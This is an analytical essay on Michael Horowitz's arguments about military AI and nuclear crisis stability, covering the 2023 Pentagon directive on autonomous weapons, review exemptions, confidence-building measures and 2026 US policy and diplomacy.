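Horowitz thinks machine speed is more dangerous in some uses than in others. He told the Texas National Security Review that an uncrewed fighter could fly a mission faster and more effectively than a pilot while still being supervised by the person who sent it. He said people worry more about speed in running a whole campaign. His example was an American commander in the Indo-Pacific who let an algorithm choose the targets and match them with sensors and weapons in a war against a very large country. The algorithm would then replace human judgement, and an accident could spread further before anyone stepped in.

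The distinction helps show which systems need the most caution, but it is less clear in practice. Horowitz and his co-authors argued in 2019 that many faster engagements can add up to a faster campaign. Software can also speed up a campaign without taking command of it. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the Iraq War.

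In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used the same system to get information in minutes instead of hours or days. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers. People still made the decisions, but an opponent without secure forces might fear that pace as much as it would fear an algorithm in command.

### Which states feel secure

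Horowitz's claim fits what is publicly known about several nuclear states. The United States, which has the most reason for confidence, has shown little interest in giving AI a central role in its nuclear forces. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker, has discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers and developed the Poseidon torpedo. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter because it feared losing its leadership in a first strike.

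Horowitz and colleagues describe a less familiar Soviet case that also fits, a computer program called VRYAN. The KGB developed it to track the balance of forces and warn Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that matched their leaders' fears, which the program's assessments then reinforced. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected a real attack. VRYAN shows how an insecure state may come to rely on software for a decision as important as whether to strike first, and it was dangerous even without machine speed.

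Horowitz worries most about North Korea, though he admits he has no idea what its leaders think about AI. A country with a small and vulnerable arsenal might fear that even a conventionally armed enemy could kill its leaders before they ordered a launch. It would then see launch on warning and pre-delegating launch authority as ways to protect itself. He more tentatively includes Pakistan in this group.

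He also worries about autocracies, whether or not their forces are secure. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and organize their armies to prevent coups, sometimes in ways that make them fight less well. AI could let a few loyal operators do the work of many, leaving fewer people who might refuse a launch order.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues nearly the opposite, that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a nuclear launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

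The two views are partly compatible, since an autocrat could keep the decision and automate everything that follows it. That would remove the risk of disobedience, but also the chance that someone like Petrov would question a mistaken order. China does not fit neatly with Horowitz's argument either. It is an autocracy and has worried for decades about an American first strike, yet it has joined the United States in endorsing human control of nuclear weapons.

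Horowitz's most important concession is that few states may have the secure retaliatory forces his argument depends on. He told the Texas National Security Review that one could argue that only the United States has reliable second-strike forces, because Russia and China have long feared that an American attack could destroy their leadership. If AI makes American conventional weapons fast and accurate enough, almost every other nuclear state might have a reason to take risks. Crisis stability depends on both sides, so American confidence would do little to preserve it if the other side was ready to launch on the first warning.

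Horowitz notes that an insecure state could reduce its need for dangerous uses of AI by building a larger arsenal or better launchers, which may be part of the reason for China's nuclear build-up. Arms control that limits the number of weapons could therefore make automation more attractive.

Horowitz gave another reason he might be wrong. Nuclear forces share sensors with conventional ones, so he expects some AI to enter nuclear warning even where governments try to keep it out. Each addition might work well, though not perfectly, and together they might interact in ways nobody could measure. Automation tends to make systems more tightly coupled, meaning that one action triggers the next with less time for people to step in. He said that such a risk is hard even to articulate, which makes it difficult to weigh, but confidence in retaliation would do little to prevent it.

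### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Horowitz treats a state's confidence that it can retaliate as established before AI arrives, but AI could also reduce that confidence. Drones might watch mobile missile launchers continuously while algorithms combine the drones' images with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, and software could improve the search for them.

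To prevent retaliation, an attacker must find almost all of the other side's weapons at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and on average two or three survive. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 60 per cent. A modest improvement in tracking could therefore greatly increase the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher. A single breach of the network that controls the launchers could also expose many of them together.

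Horowitz acknowledges that these dangers would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. Yet his main evidence about the pace of progress is a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected a machine to be able to do mathematical research by itself in about 45 years. He cites the survey to show how widely experts disagreed, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85, but it was already badly out of date when his article appeared.

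In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Claude therefore didn't quite work alone, but the proof came decades before the average forecast.

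Forecasts of slow progress in AI are therefore a poor reason for confidence in hidden forces. The physical difficulty of finding those forces is a better one. An AI writing a proof works only with symbols, and a computer can check each step immediately. Software hunting a submarine depends on sensors picking up a faint sound in a noisy ocean, and its operators may never learn whether a detection was correct. Underwater drones have to be quiet and stay out for long periods on limited power, and water makes it hard for them to report what they find. Horowitz expects that monitoring even the passages British and Chinese submarines must use would require better batteries and smaller electronics, because it would take so many sensors.

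On land, a launcher still has time to move before a weapon arrives, and the defender will try to hide it. AI may also speed up research on batteries and sensors, but someone would still have to manufacture and deploy the equipment. These obstacles could be overcome sooner than Horowitz expected but still more slowly than those in mathematics. A government might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate even earlier, if it sees what AI has done elsewhere and assumes that its submarines will become vulnerable next.

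### Conventional attacks between secure nuclear states

A second-strike capability discourages a nuclear first strike, but it does much less to discourage a first strike in a conventional war, the kind of war Horowitz began with in 2019. Two navies with autonomous drones in range of each other may both gain by firing first, even if their countries' nuclear submarines are safe. If neither government expects the fight to become nuclear, the values in the calculation can return to −40 and −100, which brings the threshold back down to 40 per cent.

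Secure arsenals might even make such a fight more likely. In what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, rivals who feel sure that neither will start a nuclear war become more willing to fight below that level. The roundtable's *Introduction* offers the war in Ukraine as a possible example, since Russia and the West have done each other serious harm while avoiding nuclear use.

It also raises the possibility of a conventional attack on the nuclear forces. An attacker that used only conventional missiles or cyber weapons might expect its victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear weapons, even if the victim had lost many of its own. The victim could still retaliate, but the attacker would be less certain that it would, and the −90 that kept the threshold high depends on that certainty.

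## The 2023 Pentagon directive and what it does about speed

Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022 to work on policy for AI and other new technologies. He was the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and became deputy assistant secretary in July 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. He was therefore still directing the office on 25 January 2023, when the department issued a new version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

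Inside Defense reported that Horowitz was leading the update, and DefenseScoop later credited him with a major role. But Paul Scharre, one of his co-authors in 2019, had led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, approved the revision. Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023).

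He gave a fuller explanation a year later in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Outsiders suspected that the Pentagon was secretly building killer robots, while some of its own officials believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons. Horowitz wanted the revision to make clear what the policy allowed, and he stressed that the directive did not prohibit any weapon.

### Human judgment without approval of each shot

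The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the central standard from 2012. Designers must leave a weapon's commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Such a requirement would rule out autonomous weapons altogether. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

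Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who picks the target. An operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software guides the missile and times the shot. If the operator tells the missile to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous. Scharre (2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary.

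The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for new instructions. The limit on area is new, and Scharre concluded that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams without limit. These limits should help to contain an accident, but the directive does not specify them in minutes or kilometres, and a fast weapon can do a lot of damage in a short time and a small area.

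Before fielding a weapon, the military must test it realistically against an adaptive enemy and look for unanticipated behaviour. Engineers must also be able to reprogram it quickly enough to correct faults. These precautions help prevent accidental escalation, but they are weakest for the encounter between rival swarms that worried Altmann and Sauer. The directive also allows some risk, since its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

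### Who reviews a weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The reviewers check the weapon's design, testing, legality and controls. A substantial change to its software or mission requires a new review. Horowitz told CSIS that getting so many senior officials to approve a weapon was "a huge bureaucratic lift".

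A permanent working group, created in 2023, helps weapons programmes find out whether they need a review and prepares the papers for it. Scharre noted that the old directive had not told programmes where to send a request. He compared the two versions and found the new one stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Unchanged |
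| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons perform as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised weapons defending a staffed base | Exempt from senior review if people are at the same site | Also exempt if connected over a network from elsewhere |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
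| Request for a waiver | The reviewing officials together | Any one of them |

The waiver lets the deputy secretary of defence set aside the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The standard on human judgment and the general duty to test still apply. But officials are most likely to claim urgent need in a crisis, and a rival who reads the published directive will know this.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). Either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons.

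### Where the directive allows machine speed

The exemption that matters most for crisis stability covers defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or with too many weapons for a crew to handle. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have automatic modes for this purpose, in which the computer picks the targets and fires while an operator supervises. To be exempt, a weapon must target only equipment, such as incoming missiles, and must be defending a base, ship or other platform with people in it.

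This exemption is easy to justify. A crew facing dozens of missiles cannot assess each one, and requiring it to do so would make a surprise attack more likely to succeed. In Schelling's terms, a good automatic defence lowers the reward for striking first. It is also much less threatening than a weapon that searches for targets.

Human supervision may not help much when a weapon operates at machine speed. Under the directive, an operator must be able to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the operator also has to notice the error in time. In 2003, Patriot crews had the final decision to fire and still shot down friendly aircraft. The training and clear displays that the directive requires should help, but they don't give the operator more time.

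Under the old rule, Scharre wrote, people near the weapon could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version allows the supervisor to be elsewhere on a network, which an enemy may jam. In Breaking Defense's reading, the weapon may keep firing when the connection fails. That could save the base if a real attack follows the jamming, or kill people if the weapon is firing in error.

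A separate exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is even looser, because it is not limited to local defence or to fast and massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the Army could arm a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defence without a senior review, and that the robot could then fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. He added that "defending" could describe almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory.

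At sea, the same exemption could cover American uncrewed boats patrolling close to a rival's. If the rival had similar rules, each side's boats could be allowed to fire on the other's in self-defence, and only distant supervisors could intervene. Both governments could honestly call their weapons defensive. The boats would still need ordinary testing, but the three senior officials would not have to consider how such an encounter might escalate.

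The directive excludes some of the fastest systems. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, where Robert Work had said machines were likely to act alone, or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. The second exclusion probably covers much of the software that finds targets and drafts plans. A commander could therefore run a campaign at machine speed using weapons that the directive classes as semi-autonomous.

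### A rule for one military

The directive can make American accidents less likely, which in Schelling's model lowers the chance of an attack that nobody meant to launch. It does much less to reduce the fear of fast defeat. A rival that fears losing its forces in the first hour of a war will not feel safer because three American officials have certified that the weapons work. It may feel less safe, since a reliable weapon is more useful in a planned attack.

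This is not a serious flaw in a document about buying and using weapons, but it limits what Horowitz's work on the directive could do about the problem he described in 2019. A government could follow the whole directive and still leave its opponent with a strong reason to adopt launch on warning.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. In the same review, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to stop the weapons from spreading. The directive binds only the Defense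 Department, not the CIA.

Horowitz answered that the directive was good governance and that American weapons must comply with the laws of war whether or not they are autonomous. He added that an unsafe or unpredictable weapon is no use to a commander, so the Pentagon has more reason than anyone to prevent failures.

Horowitz and his critics largely agree about the directive's effect but disagree about whether it is desirable. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought that programme managers would take a clear procedure as permission to proceed, and Horowitz wanted officials to stop assuming that the policy forbade autonomous weapons. The critics seem to have the stronger point on crisis stability, because an arms race would involve weapons that work as intended and Horowitz's answer deals with malfunctions. But their remedy, a binding treaty, depends on rivals trusting one another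 to obey it.

### Agreements between rivals

Horowitz has doubted for years that binding, verifiable arms control is possible for most military AI. Verification would require a government to let a rival's inspectors connect to its nuclear systems and examine the software. He told the Texas National Security Review that it was already hard to get states to let others count their missiles. He expects verification to become harder as AI enters every military system.

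Horowitz therefore prefers confidence-building measures, such as notification or information sharing, which are less formal than arms control and are meant to prevent unintended war. The United States introduced one such measure, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. It extends the approach of Directive 3000.09 to foreign policy, with commitments to appropriate testing and to the laws of war. By January 2024, 51 states, including the United States, had endorsed it, though Russia and China had not. Horowitz put the number at 60 in 2026. The declaration may make an accident between two endorsers less likely, but without China's endorsement it could do little in a Pacific crisis.

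Horowitz has also proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the original, the two navies shared information and notified each other about their movements so that neither would mistake an encounter for an attack. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The new agreement would do the same for systems that use machine learning, especially those already in the field.

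Suppose an American uncrewed boat rams a Chinese patrol ship. Washington could use the agreement to report a software fault before Beijing decided how to respond. But a government that had ordered the collision would send the same message, and China could not inspect the boat's software to check whether the fault was real. The message would be more believable if the two countries had already exchanged honest reports about smaller accidents. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and notes that states may share little because they fear revealing what their systems can do or helping a rival improve its own.

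Under his narrower proposal for nuclear weapons, states would promise to keep a human in control of any decision to launch, but could still use AI in early warning. Several governments have already made such pledges. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment that year, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

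The pledges' main weakness, which Horowitz identifies himself, is that states unsure of their second-strike capability have the least reason to sign, because an automatic trigger could retaliate even if a first strike killed their leaders. The pledges are therefore likely to come most easily from the states that least need them. They also don't restrict launch on warning or pre-delegation, since a person can make the decision in both.

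Because verification is so unlikely, Horowitz relies heavily on the self-interest of leaders, who want to keep the final say. That self-interest is a good reason to believe the pledges about launch itself, but a much weaker reason for a government to believe that its rival's drones will wait for an order.

### Moving faster

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to move faster, despite the caution in these proposals. In 2026 he told the Texas National Security Review that American military innovation suffered far more from going too slowly than too quickly, and that it was time to "hit the accelerator" on uses of AI that had proved effective. He thought critics often treated experiments and prototypes as signs of danger when they were part of how the military finds out what works.

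He made similar arguments in office. He supported Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, with China as the main concern. He told CSIS that militaries once had to choose between precision and large numbers but now needed "precise mass". He had also learned from the war in Ukraine that autonomy is valuable when an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot.

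Much of this is consistent with his warnings. He has never opposed military AI as such, and in his 2018 theory slow adoption was itself a danger. He also believes that training and experience help people learn to avoid automation bias. Adopting a tested algorithm quickly is also different from rushing an untested one into service.

Horowitz has conceded that better American conventional forces could make other nuclear states doubt their ability to retaliate. An algorithm that finds mobile missile launchers could be proven effective, well supervised and free of automation bias, and still push Russia or China towards launch on warning. "Proven to be effective" tests whether AI works for its user, and he has not explained how the Pentagon should weigh its effect on a rival's fears. That leaves his case for speed convincing for logistics and missile defence but incomplete for weapons and surveillance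 that could threaten nuclear forces.

### The directive and diplomacy in 2026

The Pentagon has since moved further towards speed. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then created a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent 2026) describes that process as historically lengthy. Some of these weapons would already qualify for the exemption for supervised defences.

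These orders do not by themselves repeal Directive 3000.09. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in July 2026 for updating the department's definitions, which suggests that the 2023 wording had survived until then. Officials could also use waivers to bypass the senior review, and outsiders would be unlikely to know.

The largest change is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating under a four-star officer (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the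 defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

The new command would give Horowitz much of the scale he asked for. Directive 3000.09 applies to all combatant commands, so it would cover this one. But the directive assigns the duty to submit new weapons for review to the military departments, Special Operations Command and various defence agencies. If the new command gets similar powers to develop and buy weapons, the Pentagon will probably have to amend the directive to say who is responsible for them. None of the milestones Vincent reported concerns the review.

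On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and even a binding text would not solve the problem of inspecting software. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

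Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen the same month. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks included it. It is also unclear what "involved" means, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is involved in the decision even if software chooses every target.

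An earlier step may be more useful in a crisis. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If the two militaries use the channel for accidents with drones and other autonomous systems, it could become a modest version of the incidents agreement Horowitz proposed.
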